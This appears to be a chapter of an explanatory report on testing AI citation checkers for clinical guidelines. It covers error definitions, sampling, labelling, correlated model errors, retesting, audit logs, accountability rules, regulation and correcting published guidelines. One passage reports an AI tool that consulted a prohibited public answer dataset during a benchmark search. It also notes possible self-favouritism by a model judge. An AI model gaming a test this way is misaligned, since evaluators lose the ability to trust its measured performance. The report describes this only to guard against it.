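The estimates for the guideline with 400 citations assumed that the checker catches 51% of quotation errors and passes 80% of sound citations. Published rates like these depend on the subject, the authors' writing, access to full papers and the definition of an error, so a panel can't assume they hold for its own documents and has to measure them on its own citations. The first test takes about 100 person-hours, nearly all spent reading, and later tests can reuse most of that work.

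### Defining the errors to catch

The panel should define an error before anyone labels a citation, because published schemes differ. Sarol and colleagues class a misquoted number as a minor error, while He and colleagues class it as a major one. If a guideline misquotes a 10 mg dose as 20 mg, a checker that misses the mistake has lower recall for major errors under He's scheme but not under Sarol's. For clinical use, a better definition of a major error is any mismatch with the source that could change what a doctor does. That definition includes wrong doses. It also includes results applied to the wrong patients, which both schemes can class as minor.

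The definition should also cover how to label secondary quotations, groups of references that don't show which paper supports what, and citations with two errors, which both teams labelled by the more serious error. Errors should be counted per quotation, because counting them per reference inflates the error rate, as Mogull's recalculation showed.

Specific questions produce more consistent labels than general ones. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) had language models grade answers to unsolved biomedical research questions. Their scores had a correlation of 0.35 when they used general scales and 0.82 when each question came with a fixed list of five to eight concrete criteria. Specific questions would probably help people too, since "Does the source report this outcome in these patients?" leaves less to judgement than "Does the source support the claim?"

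### Drawing a local sample

The panel should draw citations at random from its own recent guidelines, so that the sample contains errors and sound citations in their natural proportions. A set of only known errors would measure recall but not false alarms. A tool can have perfect recall and still raise many false alarms, as *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* shows. Three tools had to decide which of 102 papers dealt substantially with a certain weather pattern. All three identified all 18 that did, a recall of 100%, but they also chose 40% to 79% of the 84 papers that mentioned it only in passing, so their precision was about 21% to 35%.

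The checker must not have access to the labels. In the same study, one tool used the public dataset containing the correct answers during a search, although its instructions prohibited this. The researchers did not score that search. The panel should keep its labels off the web and out of the checker's instructions and training data.

At the error rates in Baethge and Jergas's review, a sample of 300 citations would contain about 50 errors, 24 of them major. The results might look like this (the numbers of flags are invented):

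| Experts' label | Citations | Flagged | Share flagged | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major error | 24 | 18 | 75% | 55% to 88% |
| Minor error | 26 | 10 | 38% | 22% to 57% |
| Sound | 250 | 30 | 12% | 9% to 17% |

The overall recall of 56% does not show how recall differs between major and minor errors. Precision also needs a breakdown by severity. Of the 58 flags, 31% identify major errors, 17% identify minor ones and 52% are false alarms.

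The interval for major errors is wide because there are only 24 of them. Narrowing it to about ten percentage points either way would take about 72 major errors, which would require labeling about 900 citations. Few panels could label that many, but several could pool their sets. A few citations from each of many guidelines are better than many from one, because authors tend to repeat their own mistakes.

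### Labelling and setting a threshold

Two experts should read each source in full and record a label, a severity and the passage they relied on, without seeing the checker's verdict or each other's labels. They then discuss any disagreements, and a third person settles any that remain. The panel should keep the original labels as a record of how much the experts disagreed.

The people who label a test set should practise first. Sarol's five students all labelled citations of the same ten articles and discussed them, then worked in pairs on another 20 articles before labelling the other 70 alone. A second student then reviewed and corrected the labels for those 70. This saves time, but a reviewer who sees an existing label may simply accept it, so in a test set both experts should label the citations independently.

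The panel has to choose the score at which the checker flags a citation or, if the checker gives fixed verdicts, whether "partially supported" counts as a flag. It can set the lowest recall it will accept for major errors, then choose the setting that reaches that recall with the fewest flags. It should choose the setting on one half of the sample and measure performance on the other, because the setting that looks best on any set of citations does so partly by luck. With 300 citations, each half has only about 12 major errors, which is another reason to pool.

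### How far to trust the labels

Experts disagree often enough to affect the results. Agreement in the main studies was:

| Labels | Raters | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Sarol and colleagues, first round | Five life-science students | 0.18 |
| Sarol and colleagues, second round | The same students | 0.31 |
| He and colleagues, six classes | Three information scientists | 0.748 |
| He and colleagues, three classes | The same scientists | 0.752 |
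| Seven older audits | Various | 0.73 on average (0.61 to 0.96) |

The agreement of 0.31 probably understates the quality of Sarol's final labels, because the team measured it before the later reviews and corrections. The average kappa for the older audits may be too high, because only seven of the 46 studies in Baethge and Jergas's review reported kappa, and researchers whose raters disagreed had less reason to report it. In He's study, merging the four kinds of major error into one class barely changed the agreement, so the experts probably disagreed mostly about whether a citation was wrong and how seriously, and seldom about the kind of major error.

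Because errors are rare, a few wrong labels can distort a checker's scores. Suppose that 50 of 300 citations are wrong. The experts overlook five of these and mislabel ten of the 250 sound ones as errors, so they list 55 errors, of which 45 are real. A perfect checker would flag all 50 wrong citations, but measured against the experts' list, its recall would be 45 of 55, or 82%, and its precision 45 of 50, or 90%.

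Jin and colleagues also compared human and machine labels on 100 pairs from Med-V1's training data. Three annotators scored each pair alone on a five-point scale, then agreed on a final score. Their individual scores matched the final ones for 54, 57 and 69 pairs, while the synthetic labels, chosen by a vote among language models, matched for 74. With the scale reduced to three classes, the annotators matched for 73 to 78 pairs and the synthetic labels for 87.

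This result shows that one person's label is a weak standard, even for an abstract, but it doesn't show that models judge citations better than experts. The lead over the best annotator on the five-point scale is within the margin of error. Jin and colleagues drew the 100 pairs from those that had already passed a filter for agreement among the models, so some of the hardest cases were probably missing. Nobody read the full papers.

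Benchmark labels are uncertain too. The 200 Med-V1 answers that Jin and colleagues' annotators reviewed, all marked wrong on the benchmarks, break down as follows:

| Annotators' finding | Cases |
|---|---|
| The model's answer was also acceptable | 127 |
| The claim was faulty | 12 |
| The model misread the evidence or lacked knowledge | 19 |
| The model read the evidence correctly but drew the wrong conclusion | 42 |

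About 70% of the apparent errors were therefore disputable labels or bad claims, which is a good reason to ignore differences of one or two points between checkers on these benchmarks. Missing an error that two experts found independently should still count against a checker, so the panel should report recall for those errors separately.

An answer can also be acceptable on a benchmark and still let an error through. The annotators accepted "partial agreement" for the claim about four treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder, although the source covered only two. Jin and colleagues counted partial agreement as support in their test of chatbots, so a guideline making this claim would pass under their rule.

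### When models supply the labels

If a panel saves reading time by having a language model label the test set, the test becomes circular, because any mistake that the labelling model and the checker share counts as a correct answer.

Suppose a set contains 50 errors. The labelling model misses 25 and the checker also misses 25, and 20 of these are errors that both miss. The labelling model's list has 25 errors, and the checker flags 20 of them, so its recall appears to be 80% when it is actually 50%. If the two models' mistakes were unrelated, they would have about 12 or 13 misses in common, and the measured recall would be about 50%.

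Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, observed this effect on multiple-choice questions. They scored models against the answers of another model, the judge, instead of the correct answers. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked shared wrong answers as right. It underrated more accurate models because it gave them no credit for correct answers that it had missed.

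The evaluation of Med-V1 is only partly circular, because language models wrote and labelled its training examples but people labelled the benchmarks on which Jin and colleagues tested it. Circularity is a more serious problem in their test of chatbots, where Med-V1 judged GPT-4o's citations. One of the three models that labelled Med-V1's training data was GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o. If Med-V1 learned any of that family's mistakes, it may have judged GPT-4o's citations too leniently.

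OpenBioRQ shows how much a result can depend on the judge. Three models answered open research questions with the help of search tools such as PubMed. Nearly all of their 4,863 citations led to real records. Two other runs of language models, one with GLM-5.1 and one with Claude Opus 4.7, then judged from titles and abstracts whether each cited paper supported its claim. The share that did not, which Jeong calls the wrong-paper rate, was:

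| Model that supplied the citations | Real citations | GLM-5.1 as judge | Opus 4.7 as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 56.7% | 64.9% |
| All three | 4,649 | 15.9% | 10.6% |

GLM-5.1 was stricter than Opus when checking the other two models and more lenient when checking itself. This suggests favouritism, but the gap is only about eight citations and could be due to chance.

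The judges differed even more over partial support. GLM-5.1 classed 37.4% of the citations as fully supported and 46.7% as partly supported. Opus classed 28.1% as partly supported, which leaves about 61% with full support. A panel that flagged partial support would therefore have many more citations to review with GLM-5.1 than with Opus.

The judges agreed well on the simpler question of whether a citation was to the wrong paper, with a kappa of 0.755 on 118 citations. A person without medical expertise then labelled 50 of these without seeing the judges' verdicts. The person found six wrong papers, while Opus found 11 and GLM-5.1 found 18. Both models caught five of the person's six, but kappa with the person was only 0.51 for Opus and 0.29 for GLM-5.1. The sample over-represented suspect and disputed citations, which makes agreement harder.

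Jeong suggests that the models may flag too much, or that the person may have accepted papers that were on the right subject but didn't establish the claim. Only experts could settle the question, and Jeong does not yet have expert labels for the citations. Until then, 15.9% and 10.6% are two models' estimates, and the true rate may not lie between them.

Model-written reference answers are no safer than model-written labels. OpenBioRQ includes such answers as background for grading, but model judges rated about 74% of the citations in these answers as not supporting the claim, so Jeong did not use the answers as a standard.

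### Whether a second model is an independent check

A panel could run a second model and trust any citation that both models pass. This works well only if the models make different mistakes. Several studies suggest that models often make the same ones, though none of these studies tested citation checking.

The closest is by Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, which is much like a support check on a single sentence. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. On the main set of 1,000 items, the models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. For *k* models whose errors have an average correlation *r*, the number of independent votes they are worth is

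*k* / [1 + (*k* − 1)*r*]

This makes the nine models equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more similar models can't raise that number above 1/*r*, or about 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, though we would expect fewer than one such item by chance. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model.

Stronger models still tend to be wrong on the same cases. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the better of two responses in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. If two models are each wrong 8% of the time and their errors correlate at 0.56, then when one is wrong, the other is also wrong about 60% of the time (0.08 + 0.56 × 0.92), compared with 8% if their errors were independent. Using models from different companies did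 not help, since the correlation between companies (0.42) was about the same as among Google's own models (0.40).

Some of this correlation may come from wrong labels, because every good model will disagree with a wrong label. Hossain and colleagues found that changing up to 10% of the labels at random made little difference for a group of ten weaker judges. Wrong labels could matter more for models that are wrong on only 8% of items.

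In the guideline with 400 citations, the checker missed 33 of 68 errors. A second model with the same recall would find about 17 of those 33 if its misses were independent of the checker's, about ten if they were as correlated as in Kohli's study, and about seven if they had the correlation found for the strongest models. These figures are rough because the correlations come from other tasks, but they show that a second model is useful, though much less so than it would be if its misses were independent.

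Disagreement between models is more useful than agreement. In Kohli's study, the nine models were unanimous on 319 items and right on 90.9% of them. On the other 681, the majority was right about 63% of the time. If people had reviewed every item without a unanimous verdict, they would have seen about 90% of the majority's mistakes but would have had to read 68% of all the items.

When checkers disagree, a majority vote can discard the correct answer. For 98.4% of the multiple-choice questions in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models chose the right answer. The majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model (90.5%), because models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A panel with two checkers should therefore send disagreements to a person rather than add models to outvote one of the checkers.

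### Looking for errors among passed citations

Once the checker is in use, people see its false alarms but not the errors it misses. To estimate how many it misses, the panel can have people check a random sample of the citations the checker passed against the full papers.

If readers check 300 passed citations and find no errors, the true error rate among passed citations is probably below 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of finding no errors would be 0.99^300, or 4.9%. When no errors are found, the upper limit of the 95% range is roughly 3 divided by the number of citations read, so a clean sample of 100 shows only that the rate is probably below 3%. This calculation assumes that the readers find every error. If they miss one in five, the limit for 300 citations rises to about 1.25%.

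Even a 1% error rate among unflagged sentences can mean many missed errors. Jin and colleagues' model left about 54,000 guideline sentences unflagged, so finding no errors in a sample of 300 would have been compatible with up to 540 missed errors. Given the estimated 860 real errors among the flags, recall would then have been at least about 61%.

A sample of the citations a checker has passed will usually contain some errors. Suppose a medical society runs a checker on 10,000 citations over a year. The checker flags 2,500, and people confirm 1,000 of these as errors. Two experts then read 300 of the 7,500 passed citations and find 24 errors (8%), nine of them major.

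| | All errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed among the flags | 1,000 | 600 |
| Found in 300 passed citations | 24 | 9 |
| Estimated among all 7,500 passed citations | 600 | 225 |
| 95% range for that estimate | 408 to 872 | 119 to 420 |
| Estimated recall | 62.5% | 73% |
| 95% range for recall | 53% to 71% | 59% to 83% |

The society should correct the 24 errors, but about 576 similar ones probably remain in citations that nobody has read. The 24 may have something in common. If, for example, 14 of them involve numbers that appear only in tables, the society could have people read every citation of that kind and then draw a new sample from the rest. If there is no pattern, the society needs a lower threshold, a better checker or more reading.

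If people already read every high-stakes citation, the sample only needs to cover background citations. When readers record their own verdict before seeing the checker's, comparing the two gives a continuing measure of the checker's recall on high-stakes citations without extra reading.

### Retesting after a change

A new model, a reworded instruction or a different search method can change the results, so the checker needs a new test after each one. The labelled citations can be reused, and running 300 of them costs about three dollars at He and colleagues' prices. At that price, a panel can also repeat the test every month in case the supplier has changed the model without notice.

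The panel should compare verdicts citation by citation. Suppose an update raises the number of major errors caught from 18 to 19 of 24. The new version may have caught four errors that the old one missed, but missed three that the old one caught. Someone should read those three to see whether the update introduced a weakness. Catching one more error is far too small a gain to show that the update is better.

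An unchanged checker can also give different verdicts from one run to the next. Jeong reran three models five days apart with the randomness setting turned off. Only 78% to 81% of questions had the same pass-or-fail result both times, partly because the models searched live databases and varied how they searched them. A checker working from saved papers should vary less. Running the old version twice shows how much verdicts vary without an update, which helps in judging whether the update caused a difference.

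If the panel repeatedly adjusts the checker's instructions to do well on the same 300 citations, the score will gradually stop predicting how the checker performs on others. The panel can limit this by replacing some of the 300 each year with newly labelled citations, including errors that the checker missed.

### A log for reconstructing verdicts

Since a second run may give a different answer, the panel needs a record of the original one. For each citation, the log should contain:

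| Record | What it allows someone to see |
|---|---|
| The citing sentence, reference and draft version | What the authors had written at the time |
| The claim as the software extracted or rewrote it | Whether the software cut or changed the claim |
| The source's identifier, version and download date, and whether the software had the abstract, full text and tables | What evidence was available |
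| The retrieved passages and their locations | Whether the search or the judgement failed |
| The model version, complete instructions, settings and threshold | How to repeat the check |
| The full output, including failed lookups | Whether a technical fault affected the verdict |
| Each reader's verdict before and after seeing the checker's, with the reason for any change | Whether the checker influenced the decision |

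Two faults in Jeong's own software show why these details matter. About 11% of the extracted claims were fragments of references, which the judge marked as unsupported because they contained nothing to assess. An early existence check also counted temporary connection failures as missing papers, which inflated the number of fabricated references more than tenfold. In a list of verdicts, both faults would look like authors' mistakes.

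Jeong saved about 29,000 search requests with the responses the models received, so other researchers can grade the same runs with a different judge. For a separate check of whether the research questions were still open, Jeong kept only summaries of the evidence, so anyone repeating that check has to search a literature that has since changed.

A panel should save the text that the checker used, not just a link to it. If a licence forbids keeping the whole paper, the log can hold the relevant passages, their page numbers and a hash of the file, which is a short code computed from its contents. Anyone with a lawful copy can compute its hash and compare it with the logged one to confirm that the file is the same.

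## Who answers for automated checks in clinical guidance

A log can show that a checker missed an error because it never retrieved the right table, but someone still has to correct the guideline and warn the doctors who use it. The organisations that have published rules on AI in evidence work agree that people are responsible for the result, whatever software they used. It is less clear which people are responsible, because a misquoted result can pass from an author to a journal, then to a guideline panel, the body that issues the guideline and finally a clinician. At any stage, someone may have run it through a supplier's checker that found no problem.

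### What each party can check and correct

| Party | Can check | Should disclose | Can correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author of a paper | Every reference, against the passage they relied on | Any AI used to find or write references | The manuscript; after publication, only by asking the journal |
| Journal | Existence and retractions for every submission, support for selected claims | Whether it screens references, and how | Papers it has published |
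| Guideline panel | High-stakes citations against the full papers, and whether the evidence justifies the recommendation | The checker, its test results, and how many citations nobody read | The wording and the recommendation |
| Issuing body | Whether the panel followed its procedure | Its rules on AI, and every change to a published guideline | The published guideline, by amending or withdrawing it |
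| Tool supplier | The software, on test sets | Test data, known weaknesses, changes of version | The software only |
| Clinician | The source of a recommendation that looks wrong for a patient | Suspected errors, to the issuing body | The care of that patient |

No single text lays down this division. It follows from which documents each party has and which it has the authority to change.

Authors are the first to answer for a reference because they chose the source and can check it more easily than anyone after them. Howard Bauchner and Frederick Rivara, who have both edited journals in the JAMA group, hold that authors must answer for every reference. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), whose recommendations many medical journals follow, has also added guidance on authors' responsibility for the accuracy of their references (ICMJE, 2025) and a section on AI in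 publishing (ICMJE, 2026). These recommendations bind an author only if the journal adopts and enforces them.

An author can be responsible for a bad reference and still fail to notice it. Maxim Topaz, who led the *Lancet* audit of fabricated references, told MedPage Today (2026) that he regularly uses AI tools to polish his writing. After he submitted one paper, the journal's staff told him that a citation led to no source. He was "deeply embarrassed", and the experience prompted the audit.

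A journal can correct only what it has published, so if a guideline misquotes a sound trial, the trial's journal can't correct the guideline, but it can warn readers. In 2017 the *New England Journal of Medicine* added a note to the online version of Porter and Jick's letter, warning that other writers had cited it heavily and uncritically.

The guideline panel is responsible for each sentence and recommendation, and the issuing body is responsible for the procedure used to produce them. About 70 Australian guideline developers, researchers and partner organisations discussed such procedures at a workshop in 2026. *AI in Guidelines*, a summary from Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council (NHMRC), reports their advice to treat all AI output as a draft that needs full review, verification and sign-off. For a citation checker, full verification would mean reading every citation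 it passed, which would remove most of the reason for using it. Whoever signs off should therefore also sign a statement of how many citations nobody read.

A clinician can't check 400 references before prescribing and can reasonably rely on a guideline from a reputable body. But the clinician still answers for whether the recommendation suits the patient, and is often the first to notice that a dose looks odd.

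### Which of the rules are binding

The most detailed recommendations are RAISE (Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis), by more than 30 authors from organisations that produce systematic reviews. RAISE sets out separate duties for review authors, methodologists, organisations and software developers. According to Thomas and Hair's *Introducing Responsible AI use in evidence SynthEsis (RAISE)*, review authors are expected to remain responsible for their research, show that AI does not compromise its rigour, report their use of AI fully and keep people overseeing it.

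RAISE is not binding by itself, but organisations can adopt it. Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration, JBI and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence, which all publish systematic reviews, support its aims in a joint position by Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues (2025), *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis*. It makes authors "ultimately responsible" for their reviews and for any decision to use AI in them. The word "mandate" in JBI's headline, *Global evidence leaders mandate responsible AI use*, is stronger than the wording of the position, which mostly uses "should". The four organisations can still enforce the position by refusing to publish reviews that don't follow it.

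The Guidelines International Network (GIN), which connects more than 100 organisations, has published eight principles for guideline developers on AI: transparency, preplanning, additionality, credibility, ethics, accountability, compliance and evaluation. *Guidelines International Network* (Sousa-Pinto, Marques-Cruz and colleagues, 2025) leaves developers some flexibility in how to apply them. Additionality means that using AI should improve on working without it. Accountability means that "humans should have oversight and direct the use of AI in the guideline enterprise".

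In *GIN-McMaster Guideline Development Checklist Extension for Integrating Artificial Intelligence*, Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2026) turn the principles into a 49-item checklist of tasks. They tested it on an allergic rhinitis guideline whose developers had used AI to generate questions and outcomes and to support the evidence search. For the steps already complete, the guideline met 14 items and failed 11, and another 18 did not apply. One gap was that the panel had not dealt with conflicts of interest over AI.

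The test was weaker than planned. Marques-Cruz, Sousa-Pinto and colleagues (2025), in *Protocol for the Creation of the Guidelines International Network–McMaster Guideline Development Checklist*, had planned to consult outside users and named the World Health Organization and NICE as possibilities. Because time was short, a member of the rhinitis guideline's own steering group scored it afterwards instead.

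NICE's *Our position on the use of AI in evidence generation and reporting* has a narrower scope, covering only evidence that NICE's evaluation programmes consider (NICE, 2024). In it, NICE tells manufacturers and others who submit evidence to use AI only when it has demonstrable value. The position therefore applies to a drug company that used AI to prepare its submission, but probably not to a NICE guideline committee that runs a checker on its own draft, although the same principles would make sense there. NICE also plans to add best-practice principles from its work on generative AI, so the position may change.

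| Guidance | Human oversight | Validation | Reporting | Who has to follow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISE, as summarised by Thomas and Hair | People stay responsible; AI is a companion to them | Evidence that the tool works for the proposed use | Tool, version, purpose, limits and interests | Nobody, unless an organisation adopts it |
| Joint position, Flemyng and colleagues | Expected for every use | Justify the tool, and pilot it if existing tests leave doubt | Any AI that makes or suggests judgements | Authors who publish with the four organisations |
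| GIN checklist, Marques-Cruz and colleagues | People direct the AI and answer for its output | Describe how people validated the output | Tools, methods and conflicts of interest | Panels whose organisation adopts it |
| AI in evidence submissions, NICE | AI adds to human involvement and does not replace it | Demonstrable value and a clear rationale | Declare the AI, explain the choice and describe its use | Organisations that submit evidence to NICE |

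None of these rules was written for citation checking, and the first two concern systematic reviews, so a guideline panel has to adapt them. According to the National Academies' *AI Use Across the Systematic Review Workflow* (2026), Hair presented RAISE in April 2026 at a session on updating the American standards for systematic reviews. If the committee adopts RAISE's recommendations, funders and guideline bodies that rely on those standards will have more reason to require them.

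Practice still falls short of the rules. The review *Integrating Artificial Intelligence and Automation Into Living Guideline Development* covered the use of AI to develop guidelines that panels update continually. None of the studies it included described who governed the AI or how the team ensured quality control and validation.

### Flags and passes need different safeguards

Thomas and Hair distinguish validation from verification. A team validates a tool by showing that it performs well enough for their review, and verifies an output by checking that it is correct. They ask for validation when AI screens studies or extracts data, and for human verification when generative AI drafts text or search terms.

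A citation checker needs both human review and validation. A person can verify a flag by opening the source, so a false alarm takes ten minutes to resolve. Verifying all the passes would mean reading every source behind them, so for those the panel has to rely on validation, such as a test on 300 labelled citations. Under a rule that asks only for "human oversight", a panel with 101 flags and 299 passes could review the flags carefully and never look at the passes.

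RAISE sets no minimum recall because the field has not agreed on one. It offers three decisions: proceed, proceed with mitigations, or do not proceed. For a checker that misses half of all errors, the decision would probably be to proceed with mitigations if people read every high-stakes citation anyway. It should be not to proceed if the panel plans to skip reading the high-stakes citations that the checker passes.

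### What a panel should disclose

Flemyng and colleagues ask authors to declare AI that makes or suggests judgements, but generally not AI that corrects spelling or grammar. Their examples of judgements include study eligibility and risk of bias, but they do not mention citation checks. Checking that a cited paper exists resembles checking spelling, since it compares the citation's details with a record. Checking that the paper supports a claim suggests a judgement about what a study found, so a panel should declare AI used for this.

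They also want the name and version of the tool, the date and purpose, the reasons for trusting it, its limitations, and any interests the authors have in it. For the guideline with 400 citations, a disclosure could read:

> We used [checker, version] on 14 September 2026 to compare all 400 citations with their sources. It flagged 101. Panel members read those citations and every high-stakes one, 176 in all, against the full papers. Nobody read the other 224. The checker misses about half of all quotation errors, so about 25 of the 224 probably contain one. No panel member has a financial interest in the supplier.

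Some panels will dislike printing the fourth and fifth sentences, but without them a reader is likely to assume that the software or a person cleared all 400 citations. "We checked all citations with AI" would be true of the same guideline, but a doctor would learn almost nothing from it.

### Supplier tests and conflicts of interest

Developers know their software best and can test each new version before release. Independent researchers take longer, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time they publish. But a developer also chooses the test set, the definition of an error and which results to advertise. Flemyng and colleagues hold developers responsible for assessing their tools and advise authors to consider independent evaluations whenever they exist. Flemyng and Lenkewitz, in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis*, go further and advise users to consider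 rejecting a tool if concerns remain about performance claims that only the developer has validated.

Few citation checkers have been tested independently. The accuracy figures for Med-V1 and RefVerifier come from the teams that built them. Academic teams publish their methods, so others can repeat the work, but they too have reasons to want a good result. A panel can test any product independently on citations it has labelled itself. A supplier that refuses to allow this is a poor choice.

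A supplier's statement that its product complies with RAISE needs the same caution. Nested Knowledge's *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis* explains how the company designs its review software to align with the framework. The company states that this is its own interpretation, which the RAISE authors have not endorsed. Other suppliers may be less careful, so a panel should ask who made the assessment.

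People who write the rules can have interests too. The GIN checklist has two authors who work for, and own shares in, Evidence Prime, a company that sells software to guideline developers. Thomas, a lead author of RAISE, declares that he leads the development of EPPI-Reviewer, a program for systematic reviews. Their expertise is useful, and neither set of recommendations favours a named product, at least in the published checklist. But both groups help set the standards by which customers will judge such products, and readers need to know that.

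The checklist has a sensible policy on conflicts of interest. Panel members declare financial interests and intellectual property in AI tools, update the declarations regularly, and publish how the panel managed any conflict. Someone with a significant conflict can explain how a tool works but takes no part in choosing it. For a citation checker, that person should also not set the threshold or label the test set, since lenient labels can make a product look better.

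Flemyng and Lenkewitz advise against tools whose terms allow the supplier to train models on a user's content with no way to opt out. A draft guideline is confidential, and a model trained on a panel's labelled citations could no longer be fairly tested on them. Flemyng and Lenkewitz also consider a developer's failure to answer questions a reason to choose another tool, and a panel can ask those questions before it signs a contract.

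### Medical device law and AI law

Under EU law, software is a medical device if its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing, monitoring or treating disease. The European guidance on medical software adds that it must act for the benefit of individual patients, which excludes, for example, scientific literature and generic treatment pathways. A tool that compares a guideline's sentences with its references uses no patient's data and recommends no treatment, so it is probably not a medical device. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2017 that software that uses a patient's data to detect an excessive dose is a medical device.

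The EU AI Act depends partly on the same distinction. It treats medical AI as high-risk mainly when the AI is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an outside body must assess. The Act also lists other high-risk uses, such as the triage of emergency patients, but not reference checking. *Artificial intelligence in trauma care*, a review, describes the duties for high-risk medical systems, including human oversight, technical documentation, operating logs, monitoring after sale and periodic audits. The supplier of a reference checker probably has none of these duties, but a panel could write most of them into the supplier's contract.

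In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) also considers intended use. Its guidance on clinical decision support explains when software that advises health professionals counts as a medical device. One condition for avoiding regulation is that the professional can independently review the basis of each recommendation. A checker that shows a guideline panel whether a reference supports a sentence doesn't advise on anyone's care, so this guidance probably doesn't cover it either.

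These answers are only probable because none of the laws mentions citation checking and a product's purpose can change. Suppose the supplier sells hospitals a version that recommends a dose, with checked references, after a doctor enters a patient's age, kidney function and current drugs. The citation check is now part of a product that advises on a patient, and regulators would look at the whole product. A supplier that advertises "safer prescribing" also makes it harder to argue that its tool only checks references.

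Outside device law, a supplier can still face contract or negligence claims. New EU rules that treat software as a product for liability purposes apply from December 2026. An injured patient would have to show that a defect in the checker caused the harm, which would be difficult because the error was in the draft before the checker examined it, and a panel and a doctor both made decisions afterwards.

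### Whether journals should have to screen references

Journals seem to need compulsory screening even if authors answer for every reference. In Topaz's own case, the author was conscientious and the journal still found the problem. Leaving it to publishers' discretion does not seem to have worked well, since his team found in its audit that publishers had taken no action on nearly all of the affected papers. Screening before publication also spares everyone the slower work of correcting a paper that others have begun to cite.

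The case for requiring automated checks is strongest for those that confirm a cited paper exists and has not been retracted. These checks cost little, apply the same test to every field and produce few flags once the software has filtered out formatting differences.

Compulsory support checks would be far more work. In a typical article with 85 quotations, 17% of them wrong, the checker from the earlier example (51% recall, 80% specificity) would flag about seven real errors and 14 sound citations. Reviewing those 21 flags at ten minutes each would take about three and a half hours. A journal that screened 1,000 manuscripts a year would need roughly two full-time staff to review the flags, and the checker would still miss about half of the errors.

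A journal could instead send the flags to the authors, whom Bauchner and Rivara hold responsible, and ask for the supporting passage in each case. But two in three flags are false alarms, so authors may start answering without looking. Journals should therefore be required to check that cited papers exist and have not been retracted, but checking whether those papers support the claims should be voluntary until checkers improve. A reasonable exception would be papers that recommend treatment, for which an editor could require authors to supply the passage behind every dose and every claim of benefit or harm.

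### Public and private error logs

Flemyng and colleagues want authors to make inputs, outputs, data and code public wherever possible and practical. Open records let outsiders find faults the owner missed. Hauschke and Nazarovets, for example, could trace the false retraction labels in OpenAlex because its data are public. If panels published the errors their checkers missed, other users of the same product could look for the same mistakes.

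The main argument against publishing the logs is that they include unconfirmed flags. In Jin and colleagues' audit, annotators confirmed only about a third of the flags they reviewed, so publishing every flag would have cast unwarranted suspicion on many sentences and the panels that wrote them. Logs can also contain confidential drafts and passages from subscription papers.

Panels can publish the part of the log that covers confirmed errors and their corrections, the number of flags, and the missed errors they found by sampling citations the checker had passed. They can keep unconfirmed flags, drafts and licensed text private but available to an independent auditor. The panel should hold its own copy of the whole log, because the only record may otherwise be lost if a supplier goes out of business or changes its system.

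### Correcting a guideline already in use

The response to an error depends on what a doctor might have done because of it.

| Error | Response |
|---|---|
| The claim is true but the reference is wrong | Replace the reference and record the change |
| A number is wrong but the recommendation stands | Correct it online with a dated note |
| The error could change what a doctor does | Warn clinicians at once, then review the recommendation |

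The enoxaparin figure in Jin and colleagues' audit, which slightly understated the drug's benefit, probably belongs in the second row. If every doctor were sent an alert about such errors, doctors would learn to ignore alerts.

Here is an invented example of an error from the third row. A society's guideline recommends 10 mg a day of a blood thinner for all patients with an irregular heartbeat, and cites a trial. In the trial, patients with severe kidney disease received only 5 mg, as a table in the paper shows. The checker retrieved a sentence about 10 mg and passed the citation, and the panel member who read the paper overlooked the table. Six months after publication, a hospital pharmacist notices the difference and writes to the society.

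| When | Who acts | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Issuing body | Logs the report, replies to the pharmacist, and sends the sentence and the trial to a clinician and a methodologist who did not write it |
| Day 2 | The two reviewers | Read the full paper, confirm the error, and look for other evidence on 10 mg in these patients; they find none |
| Day 2 | Issuing body and panel chair | Put a warning beside the recommendation online, and email members, hospitals and the firms that have built the guideline into prescribing software |
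| Week 1 | Panel | Looks for the same dose in the summary, the app, translations and other recommendations |
| Week 2 | Panel and issuing body | Approve and publish a new dated version; the journal that printed the guideline publishes a linked correction |
| Week 4 | Issuing body | Asks hospitals and software firms whether they have changed the dose, and follows up with those that have not |

The times are suggestions, but the warning should not wait for a panel meeting. It should name the affected patients, give both doses, and ask doctors to review anyone with severe kidney disease who takes 10 mg. It should not tell patients to stop the drug, because stopping a blood thinner abruptly can lead to a stroke. A notice headed "Correction to reference 1" would reach the same people but probably have no effect.

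The panel answers for the wrong dose, and the issuing body answers for how quickly doctors hear of it. The trial's authors and their journal did nothing wrong. The supplier answers for its product's performance, and would answer for more if it had advertised that the software reads tables. The panel should send the supplier the log entry, add the citation to its test set, and have people recheck every other dose whose source gives different amounts for different groups.

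Some copies of the wrong dose will go uncorrected, such as those on a printed card in a clinic or in an old order form. Prescribing software is the most urgent to correct, because it can repeat the wrong dose for every new patient until someone changes it. The issuing body should keep the old version online, clearly labeled, so that a doctor who later reviews a patient's treatment can see which dose the guideline recommended at the time.
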